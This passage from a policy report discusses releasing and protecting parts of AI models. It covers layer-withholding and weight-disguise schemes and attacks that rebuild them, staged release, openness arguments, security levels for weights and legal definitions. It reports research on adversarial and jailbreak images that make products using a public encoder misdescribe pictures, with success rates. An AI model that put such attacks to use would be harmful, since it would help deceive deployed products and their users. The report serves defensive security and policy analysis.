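They also proposed a replacement that mixes rows and columns. It held their attack to 1.00 times the answers-only level on average, with similar overhead to earlier schemes. They did not adapt the attack to the new disguise and do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also done well against the attack it was designed to stop, so this result is weak evidence of how long the new scheme will last. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and proposes one that aims to be both secure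 and fast.

### Knowing only some of the bits

An attacker may also get only part of each weight. *DeepSteal* (2021) is about stealing weights from a computer's memory, which may reveal only some of a weight's bits.

The first bits of a weight reveal more than the last ones. A weight stored in 8 bits has 256 possible values. Its first bit normally gives the sign, and each further bit halves the remaining range. Knowing the first three bits narrows the weight down to 32 neighbouring values, while knowing only the last three reveals almost nothing about its size.

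Results on complete models suggest that approximate weights can be quite useful. Brown and colleagues' heavily compressed Qwen model is one example, but it overstates what a thief could do, because the researchers had the full weights and could choose how to round them. In Zhang and colleagues' image tests, an attacker without the largest 1% of the weights lost little, because public weights and a few of the model's answers made up for the missing ones. Both results suggest that an attacker with the leading bits of most weights would do much better than one with only answers, particularly if the model had a public ancestor. An attacker with scattered low-order bits would probably gain nothing.

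### Withholding layers of a language model

Organisations with sensitive data often want to run a language model on their own machines and adapt it to their work. A developer could give them most of the layers and keep a few secret inside protected hardware. Customers cannot retrain the secret layers, so the developer wants to hide as few as possible.

In *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that hiding a single layer chosen by their method protected the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 against extraction about as well as hiding all 32. Seeing the other 31 layers therefore gave an attacker little help in rebuilding the model beyond what the model's answers alone provided.

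In *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (2024), the same group found that hiding a model's early layers made it much harder to rebuild and that hiding late ones helped much less. Earlier researchers, working with small models, had proposed securing only the output layer. The group's later paper, *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, reports that this fails to protect large language models.

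A secret last layer is easier to rebuild than a secret early layer, probably for two reasons. First, if only the last layer is secret, an attacker can calculate its exact inputs and see something close to its outputs, as with the private layer on a public encoder. If an early layer is secret, the attacker sees its effects only after they have passed through all the layers above. Second, an error in a rebuilt last layer affects only the final scores, while an error in an early layer gives every later layer the wrong input.

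This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that shielding the first four layers of an image network barely helped. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' attacker had public layers that closely resembled the hidden ones. A developer who trains a language model from scratch and never publishes its early layers leaves the attacker with nothing similar to start from. A developer who fine-tunes Llama 2 and then hides a layer would get much less protection, because the attacker can download the original layer.

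The encouraging results come from the people who designed the protection, as did the first encouraging results for ArrowCloak. Other groups could well find better ways to rebuild a missing early layer.

### From small models to large ones

The attacks on shielded and disguised models used networks with at most about 1.5 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b is nearly 80 times larger. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) notes that earlier shielding research focused on image networks, and that language models spread sensitive information across their layers. This would make it harder to pick out a small part to hide.

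A model's size alone probably doesn't stop the attacks on disguised weights. The attacks rely on fine-tuned weights staying close to public ones, and the fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B in the previous section differed very little from their base. Liu and colleagues' analysis also suggests that ArrowCloak's secret arrow becomes easier to find as a matrix gets wider, under conditions they checked on small models.

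The need for a public ancestor is a more serious limit. The leading companies train their largest models from scratch, so an attacker who obtained their disguised weights would have no public columns to match against. The attacks more directly threaten the many companies that fine-tune an open model and ship the result.

A copy of a model that writes text is also harder to judge. Most of the tests here had between 2 and 100 possible answers, and a copy can pick the right category even if its scores are slightly off. A copied chatbot has to stay close to the original over hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. Liu and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they rebuilt an image generator, which produces a picture in many steps. The copy's emoji kept their main subject but differed from the original's in accessories, backgrounds and outlines, and the researchers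 suggest that small errors in the recovered weights had built up from step to step.

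## What should a developer weigh before releasing part of a model?

A developer should mainly weigh how much the part would help someone attack or copy the models that stay closed, and whether something similar is already public. Current release policies focus instead on whether the published model could itself help someone write malware or make a weapon. An image encoder can do neither, so it would easily pass those tests even if publishing it made a closed product much easier to fool.

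### Releasing in stages

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that came in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

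Between stages, OpenAI monitored online forums and gave four outside research groups early access to the larger models. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by May. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. By November, students had independently reproduced GPT-2 and published a similar model, so withholding the original no longer prevented people from getting the capability.

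Each of these stages was a complete, smaller model, and its misuse gave some indication of how people would misuse the next one. How people use a published fragment, such as the output matrix, gives no indication of what they would do with the whole model.

Today the stages more often differ in the kind of access. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described releasing research papers and the general design first, then an API, and finally the weights. The gaps between stages can be too short to learn much from each one. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, customers could use the hosted version at once, and the weights followed eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, estimates that substantial research on a system's social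 effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

A staged release also fails if the weights leak between stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days after hosted access began.

Outsiders increasingly have a say in how a release is staged. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

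DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, published its own rules in December 2026. It compares each new model with existing ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers.

| The new model's ability in an area | Condition for publishing the weights |
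|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model | Further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| Equal to or above the best models of any kind | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

DeepSeek assesses its weights separately from its website and API, and tests them without the safeguards that it runs on its own servers. The journalist 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that those safeguards do not come with the downloaded file. The same reasoning applies to releasing part of a model, so a developer who wants to know how publishing an encoder would affect a product should test the product against an attacker who has the encoder.

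### Openness by degree and by component

Solaiman's 2023 paper describes six levels of access to a model, though people often use only the labels "open" and "closed". The levels are fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. She also describes three kinds of things a developer can release: the model itself, material that helps outsiders judge its risks (such as evaluation results), and material that helps them reproduce it (such as training code).

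*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that publishing a model doesn't mean people can use it. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight high-end graphics chips, costing about $200,000 in total, even with the weights rounded to save memory. That price keeps out many researchers and many people who would misuse the model. Fragments rarely have this protection, because an encoder or an output matrix usually fits on an ordinary computer. A developer should therefore assume that anyone who wants to study a published fragment can.

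Licences matter as well. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates completeness, which is how much of a model's making the developer has published, from openness, which is whether the licences let people use it freely. It lists 17 components, from the design and final weights to training data and evaluation code, and defines three classes, each requiring the components of the one below and more. One restrictive licence on a required component disqualifies the release. By this standard the language model GPT-J is open, but BLOOM is not, because its licence restricts some uses. Solaiman's paper places both at the open end of its scale.

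All of these schemes treat the weights as one item. Under White and colleagues' rules, a developer who published only a language model's output matrix would not qualify for any class. An image encoder could probably qualify as a model on its own, but the rating would not reflect whether a closed product also depends on it.

### What the attacks add

When a public model and a closed model share a part, anyone who studies the public copy is also studying the closed product. A part can pass through several companies, as OpenAI's CLIP passed through Stable Diffusion into NovelAI's private generator, and the first company has no control over what the others build. A release can also reveal information about closed models that came out years earlier. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, its embedding matrix gave outsiders clues about which strings older closed models with the same vocabulary might have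 been trained on. Before publishing a part, a developer therefore needs a list of the products that use it or are likely to.

Withholding part of a model protects that part only if it is hard to rebuild. Attackers easily rebuilt layers that a developer had made by lightly retraining public ones. Hiding a language model's early layers worked better, at least in tests by the researchers who proposed it.

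Offering an API option is also a kind of release. Solaiman recounts that people used a public testing tool to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models from OpenAI's API. Unlike released weights, an API option can be withdrawn. OpenAI and Google did restrict logit bias and logprobs, but customers kept whatever they had already collected.

API options and published components can also reveal more together than separately. For example, a classifier's exact probabilities reveal little about its private last layer until the encoder beneath it is public. A developer who publishes a component should therefore recheck API options that seemed safe before.

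Publication is permanent, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as a safety measure. A developer who releases only part of a model, unlike one who releases all of it, can still change the closed part of the system. If attackers learn to exploit a published encoder, the developer can put a different one in its product, though it would have to train a new connector and probably retrain the language model. Slightly retraining the old encoder might not be enough, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images partly carried over between models that shared their starting weights.

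The risk also depends on what is already public. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, decided to publish its Inkling models. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations examine the larger model, and fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

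Releasing a model's image encoder adds little for someone who only wants a good encoder, because they can already download CLIP or SigLIP. It is more useful to someone who wants to fool a particular product that uses that encoder, because attacks made with a different encoder work less often.

Several releases can also reveal more together than any of them does alone. A dozen fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B together revealed the exact weights they started from, which no single version revealed.

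### The case for openness

A customer who uses a model through an API has to trust the company about which model it is serving. The company could serve a weaker model than it advertised, or change the model without notice. Someone who runs published weights knows they are using the model they tested. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, although they doubt that openness makes language models more secure. They add that if the training data is public, anyone can search it for benchmark questions and find out whether a high score came from ability or from having seen the answers.

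Scientists also need a model that stays the same while they study it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with experiments on closed models. First, companies change and retire them. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the experiment. Second, a chatbot may include hidden instructions, filters and web search, so researchers can't tell what the language model itself did. Third, companies withhold useful information, such as the probabilities a doctor would need to judge how confident a model is in a diagnosis.

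| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure or compare what models do | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's answers | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes |

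Open weights sometimes fall short in the last row because explaining a model's internals can also require its training data or code.

Releasing part of a model meets some of these needs. If a company released the encoder from its product, researchers would have a fixed version of it and could check whether a wrong answer began in the encoder or at a later stage, but they still couldn't study the language model. Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight only if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer, the design, and code to run it.

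Defenders also depend on open models, and companies that publish nothing still benefit from research on them. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about language models' weaknesses came from open models and was then applied to closed ones. In research on partial access, Carlini and colleagues checked their method on six open models before trying it on OpenAI's, and the hardened encoder FARE started from CLIP's public weights.

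Openness can also help people whose data a company used without permission. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) suggests that they could use membership inference, a privacy attack, to help prove that the company trained on their pictures, and gives Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI as a case where such evidence might matter.

Releasing weights also encourages competition, because any company can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, which tends to lower prices. People can adapt the model to languages its developer neglected. Nobody can take it away from users who have the hardware to run it, an advantage that became less theoretical in 2026, when the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Thinking Machines Lab worries that without strong open models, the expertise to train and govern AI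 will collect in a few companies. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so if American developers stay closed, they will have little influence over how safe the models that everyone downloads are.

These arguments are stronger for some parts than for others. A good image encoder is useful on its own, and CLIP became a building block for many other systems. An output matrix is useful mainly to people studying the model it came from.

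### The case for caution

Zingg and colleagues think the usual comparison between released models and open-source software is misleading. Programmers can read published code, rebuild the program from it and check that the result matches what the developer shipped. When someone finds a flaw, the fix is usually a few lines of code, delivered in an update. Language models lack all these advantages. Training twice on the same data gives different weights, and almost nobody could afford to do it, so outsiders can't confirm that published weights came from the published data. Nobody can read the weights and predict what the model will do. Quick repairs, such as more safety training, often leave the flaw in place or only hide it.

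Incentives to update also differ. Someone whose browser has a security flaw wants the update because the flaw endangers them, but someone using a model to plan an attack wants to keep the flawed version, and the people in danger may never have used the model. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the balance currently favours attackers, though they expect to revisit that judgement as tools improve. They argue that a developer should judge a model's safety before release by assuming that someone will tamper with it.

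*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also emphasises that nobody can recall a released model and that fine-tuning can remove its safeguards, and it warns that current governance is not equipped to handle the consequences. Thinking Machines Lab publishes its own weights but opposes releasing weights indiscriminately. It cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

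In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models, Hedlin reports. Those who favor caution argue that defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* replies that withholding a model delays only people who have no adequate substitute. Both sides can use the same estimate, and their disagreement is largely about who has a substitute and how quickly defenders can use the time.

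Zingg and colleagues also worry that attacks built on an open model can work on unrelated closed ones, so one developer's release can weaken other developers' products. The evidence on images is mixed. Images altered to cause a wrong description worked on commercial models fairly often, but general-purpose jailbreak images almost never worked on models other than the ones used to make them.

The argument about repairs is somewhat weaker when the published part belongs to a hosted product, because the company still runs the product and can replace the encoder, add a check outside it or block an abusive account. If the product runs on customers' own devices, the argument applies almost fully.

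### One decision: publishing an image encoder

Suppose a company sells a hosted assistant that answers questions about customers' photographs. It wants to publish the image encoder it trained so that researchers and smaller companies can build on it, while keeping the connector and language model secret. The company can use published tests to answer several of the questions it should ask before the release.

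| Question | What the tests indicate |
|---|---|
| Would the product become easier to fool? | Yes. With the target's own encoder, attackers caused wrong descriptions 93% to 100% of the time on four open models. |
| Is the product safe if the encoder stays secret? | No. Pictures altered using public encoders changed commercial models' descriptions in 67% to 82% of cases. |
| Would a secret connector compensate? | Barely, if it is a simple one. A compressed connector would help a little more. |
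| Could outsiders copy the assistant? | Not with the encoder alone. Nobody has published a way to recover the hidden layers of a large language model that has no public relative. |
| Could the company change its mind? | It could not withdraw the encoder, but it could put a different one in the product. |

The first two rows come from different experiments with different limits on how much a picture could change, so the gap between them doesn't measure what publication would add. Qian and Kang's shopping tests give a better idea. Their altered photographs worked 82% of the time when the target used the same encoder as the attacker and 45% when it used SigLIP. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with the wrong encoder who made three attempts would succeed at least once with probability

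1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83

That 83% is about the same as the success rate of one attempt with the right encoder. It is probably too high, because real attempts are not independent, and a product that resists one altered picture may well resist the next. But the calculation suggests that much of the encoder's benefit to an attacker is fewer failed attempts. This matters to the company because each failed attempt is a request it might notice in its logs.

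If the company stores the encoder's vectors for customers' photographs, anyone who stole those vectors could use the published encoder to check guesses about what the photographs show. Researchers have demonstrated this with text, and pictures deserve the same caution. If the company trained the encoder on a small private collection, such as its customers' own albums, outsiders would have a better chance of finding out which pictures it used. Zingg and colleagues report that this kind of attack, called membership inference, is generally weak against large language models trained on broad data and stronger against fine-tuned ones.

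Other questions have no published answer:

- How much easier would this particular product be to fool? The company can find out before release by having its own testers compare attacks that use public encoders with attacks that use the real one.
- How many people would try? The experiments measure how often an attack works, not how often anyone attempts it. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 is one of the few attempts to look, and it covered only public forums.
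- Will someone find a better attack? Anything that researchers discover in 2028 will apply to an encoder published in 2026.
- How much would outsiders gain? CLIP shows that an encoder can be enormously useful, but it came out when there were few alternatives.

The company has options besides publishing this encoder or publishing nothing. It could lend the encoder to vetted researchers first, although gated weights tend to spread because researchers share files with colleagues. It could also train a second encoder from different starting weights and publish that one. Smaller companies would get nearly the same benefit, and attackers would again have to work without the encoder that customers rely on. But the second training run costs money, and outside auditors would no longer be examining the encoder in use.

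The choice should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could cause. If the assistant describes holiday photographs, publishing the real encoder looks reasonable once the company's own tests show that the added risk is small. If it screens uploads for nudity, approves purchases or tells people whether a news photograph is genuine, the company should keep the real encoder private and publish the second encoder.

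## How well should fragments of a secret model be protected?

A developer should probably guard every fragment as strictly as the whole model while it stays on the developer's own servers, where this takes little extra effort. Ranking the parts by how sensitive they are becomes worthwhile when one of them has to leave those servers, for example to run on customers' phones. Current security plans rarely discuss fragments. One of their main defences relies on the weights being too large to send out quickly, but a single matrix or an adapter is small enough to send quickly.

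### Five levels of security

In 2024, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a set of benchmarks that Anthropic's safety policy and the EU's code of practice both mention. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, grouped attackers by skill and resources, and described measures that would probably stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | An example of how it protects weights |
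|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | The company logs who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and the company's own staff | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits the data leaving every connection |
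| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top levels. At one extreme, experts thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, and at the other, they thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that no developer could reach SL5 at the time.

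The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, wants developers to have that option by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March and assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved software, inside a larger network with no outside connections.

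### What developers promise

Anthropic published the first company framework for managing severe AI risks in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026).

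Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 once models can greatly accelerate AI research. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research and keep central logs of all critical development work. The company will not commit to following the industry recommendations by itself, because it thinks a developer that paused would leave the least careful companies to set the pace.

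Anthropic will consider that point reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. The SL4 recommendation concerns stolen "model weights" and has no separate guidance for theft of only some of them.

### Limits on outgoing data

Because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights, a server can send answers over a slow outbound connection. Even a thief who controls the server would then need a long time to remove the whole model. An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, by contrast, could carry a one-terabyte model out in a little over two hours.

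For SL3, RAND suggests limiting how much staff can output when they run their own code on the weights, for example to 1% of the weights' size per year. For SL4, it suggests using hardware to limit every connection, with a total of perhaps 5% per year. For a one-terabyte model, these limits would be 10 gigabytes a year at SL3 and 50 at SL4.

RAND warns developers against using the full file size in this calculation. A copy with four bits per weight may work nearly as well as the original. Many models are mixtures of experts, and RAND thinks that even 25% of the weights of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities, though it cites no test of this. To be safe, RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size.

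The table applies the two example limits to a one-terabyte model with 16-bit weights. The last two rows use the sizes of gpt-oss-120b's output matrix and a rank-16 adapter for Llama 2, both described earlier.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1% a year | Time at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1,000 GB | 100 years | 20 years |
| The whole model at 4 bits | 250 GB | 25 years | 5 years |
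| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 6 years | 15 months |
| An output matrix | 1.2 GB | 6 weeks | 9 days |
| An adapter | 34 MB | 30 hours | 6 hours |

These times assume that a thief uses the entire allowance and that nobody notices, so a real theft would probably take longer. Applying RAND's tenfold discount would make every time ten times longer, but an adapter would still take less than two weeks. So a limit that protects the whole model for decades can do very little to protect its smallest parts. Developers have to protect those by restricting who can open them and by watching for copies.

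Output limits also constrain legitimate use. A chatbot that sends a million people a thousand characters each per day outputs one gigabyte a day, or 365 gigabytes a year, about seven times the SL4 example. A developer could divide the users among several protected sites, but would then have to guard a copy of the weights at each one. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use.

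Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of this problem because their enclaves serve only the company's own staff and AI systems. They require a hardware cap but let each developer set it. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it isn't. To save capacity, they suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers and sending out only summaries of results.

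In 2025, Anthropic described its own traffic limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time. It used them partly as an alarm, since unusually heavy traffic can reveal a theft in progress. Such an alarm also works best for large files.

### What the rules count as weights

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI policies). A single number meets that definition. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, but the law sets no minimum number of weights for this requirement and no particular level of security.

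The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A developer must report theft of a frontier model's weights, even the complete set, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice as one way to comply with the AI Act. The relevant obligations under the Act took effect for new models in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The part of the code that covers theft, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to keep a register of every place where they store model parameters. They must also encrypt stored copies and make it harder to extract parameters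 through software, for example by limiting output rates, though the chapter doesn't specify a limit.

Neither text mentions individual layers, encoders or adapters. The table shows what a plain reading suggests.

| Item | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix or a few layers | Covered | Probably covered, since "parameters" has no minimum |
| An adapter | Probably, as trained numbers that affect the output | Probably, since fine-tuned versions count as versions of the model |
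| A checkpoint saved during training | Unclear until training passes 10²⁶ operations | Covered unless a public model is more capable |
| A compressed copy | Probably | Probably, since the register includes all copies |
| The model's width or other design facts | No | Possibly, as "associated assets" in an incident report |

The entry for checkpoints under the EU code reflects an exemption, because signatories need not apply the security measures to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The code compares each version of a model separately, so a half-trained checkpoint could be exempt. A few layers of a finished model would still be covered, even though they can't do anything by themselves, because the comparison applies to the model they came from.

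The EU's reporting duty is broader than California's. Signatories to the code must report a serious security breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and the code lists theft of weights as an example. The definition includes unauthorised access to "weights or associated assets", even if nobody is injured. A company could still argue that losing one matrix was not serious.

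Both sets of rules are meant to apply to only a few companies. SB 53's security duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Some of the best-demonstrated attacks on partial weights work against models fine-tuned from public ones, and many businesses that ship such models are probably too small to be covered by either set of rules.

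### What has leaked so far

RAND cites two irreversible leaks of leading models, Meta's Llama in 2023 and the Mistral model in 2024, though it treats one of them as arguable. Earlier sections described two more leaks, both of commercial image generators.

| Model | How it got out | Whole or part |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Somebody leaked it before the planned release | Whole |
| NovelAI's generator | Not publicly explained | Apparently whole |
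| Llama | It spread after Meta had shared it with approved researchers | Whole |
| Mistral's private model | An early customer's employee leaked it | Whole, in compressed form |

In at least two of these cases, somebody outside the company had received the model legitimately. That may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The security failures that became public in 2026 don't appear to have exposed weights either.

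None of these leaks involved only part of a model. The clearest case of outsiders obtaining part of a closed commercial model is still the one in which researchers, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the output matrices of ada and babbage.

This is weak evidence that partial thefts don't happen. A company that stops a theft halfway may record it as a failed attempt, and neither set of rules would necessarily make it public. Incident reports to California are exempt from its public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Signatories of the EU code send their reports to regulators.

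### What protection costs

To meet RAND's SL3, a company could let no more than 100 employees run their own code on the weights under an output limit, no more than 50 access them directly in an isolated room, and no more than 20 make copies. Its security team would need at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, so a company with 3,000 employees would need a team of 150.

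Research would also slow down, partly because sensitive actions would wait for a security review. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users the full weights, so it breaks the SL3 rules as it stands. Some experts insisted that a company must limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this was neither feasible nor justified. Better tools would reduce the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run experiments on the weights without being able to read them.

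SL5 would cost far more. It requires specially built facilities, shielded equipment and chips with security features that take manufacturers years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues would also confine each enclave to one building and require anything above the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They say this may make training one model across several sites infeasible, and they list this as an open question. As a speculative alternative, they suggest carrying training updates between sites once a day.

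Strict protection can also hinder safety work. The EU code requires companies to give evaluators adequate access, including to hidden states and logits where appropriate, and to secure that access. A company that treated every intermediate number as secret would struggle to meet this requirement.

### Protect everything, or rank the parts?

The best argument for protecting every part equally is that experts have often been wrong about which parts matter. Designers of partly shielded image classifiers chose small sections to hide, and attackers rebuilt those sections from public models. Early researchers on language models suggested securing the output layer, but later tests found that hiding early layers worked much better. An attacker can also keep a stolen part while attacks improve, and even the inventors of the output-matrix attack saw no use for it at first.

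A single rule is also easier to follow and check. An auditor can compare the EU code's register with the machines that hold parameters, without having to decide how sensitive each file is.

Security staff have limited time, which is one reason to rank fragments by how much protection they need. RAND doubts that a small share of the weights, such as 1%, is useful enough to need protection, though it warns that this could change. But RAND's test is based on the number of weights, and what those weights do matters more. A large model's image encoder can hold less than 1% of the weights, yet attackers who have a product's encoder can make the product misdescribe most pictures.

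Ranking by demonstrated consequences gives a different order:

| Part | What researchers have shown | Priority outside the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| All the layers, even heavily rounded | The model still works | Highest |
| Most layers of a model fine-tuned from a public one | Attackers can usually rebuild the rest | Nearly as high |
| The image encoder of a closed product | Attackers can reliably make the product misdescribe pictures | High if the product makes important decisions |
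| An adapter trained on private records | Attackers can learn something about the records | Depends on the records |
| Some layers of a model with no public relative | Hiding one early layer protected the rest in its designers' tests | Uncertain, so high for now |
| The output matrix | It reveals the model's width and makes some other attacks cheaper | Lower |

The fifth row is the hardest to judge, because the encouraging result comes from the defence's own designers, and ArrowCloak's early results did not hold up. RAND's concern about a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model also belongs in this row. Someone could test that concern safely by removing parts of an open model and measuring what the remainder can do.

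Ranking can also miss the value of what a part reveals about a model's design. A later RAND report treats such knowledge as a separate thing to protect. It finds this knowledge much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. For example, an attacker who steals an output matrix learns the model's width, but an employee could reveal the width in a sentence. Strict controls on the matrix would therefore do little to keep the width secret unless the company also controlled its documents.

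The added burden of protecting a part as well as the full model depends mostly on where the part has to be. An output matrix normally sits on the same servers as the layers before it, so including it in the same enclave adds almost no burden. The same is true of an encoder in a hosted product. Under the SL5 draft, staff would also work on a covered model's adapters inside the enclave, because fine-tuning requires direct access to the weights. Only systems that don't need such access, including those running lower-risk models, would operate outside.

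Sometimes a phone app needs the encoder, or a customer wants most of the layers on its own machines. Keeping the part secret then means giving up the product or paying for protected hardware, and the developer needs some estimate of the harm from releasing the part to compare with either option. RAND's discount for file size is a useful model for the estimate because it allows for attacks that nobody has found yet. Separate releases can also add up, so a team that approves the release of three layers should know whether another team has already released the other thirty. The team could check this in a register of copies like the EU's if the register also recorded which parts had left.
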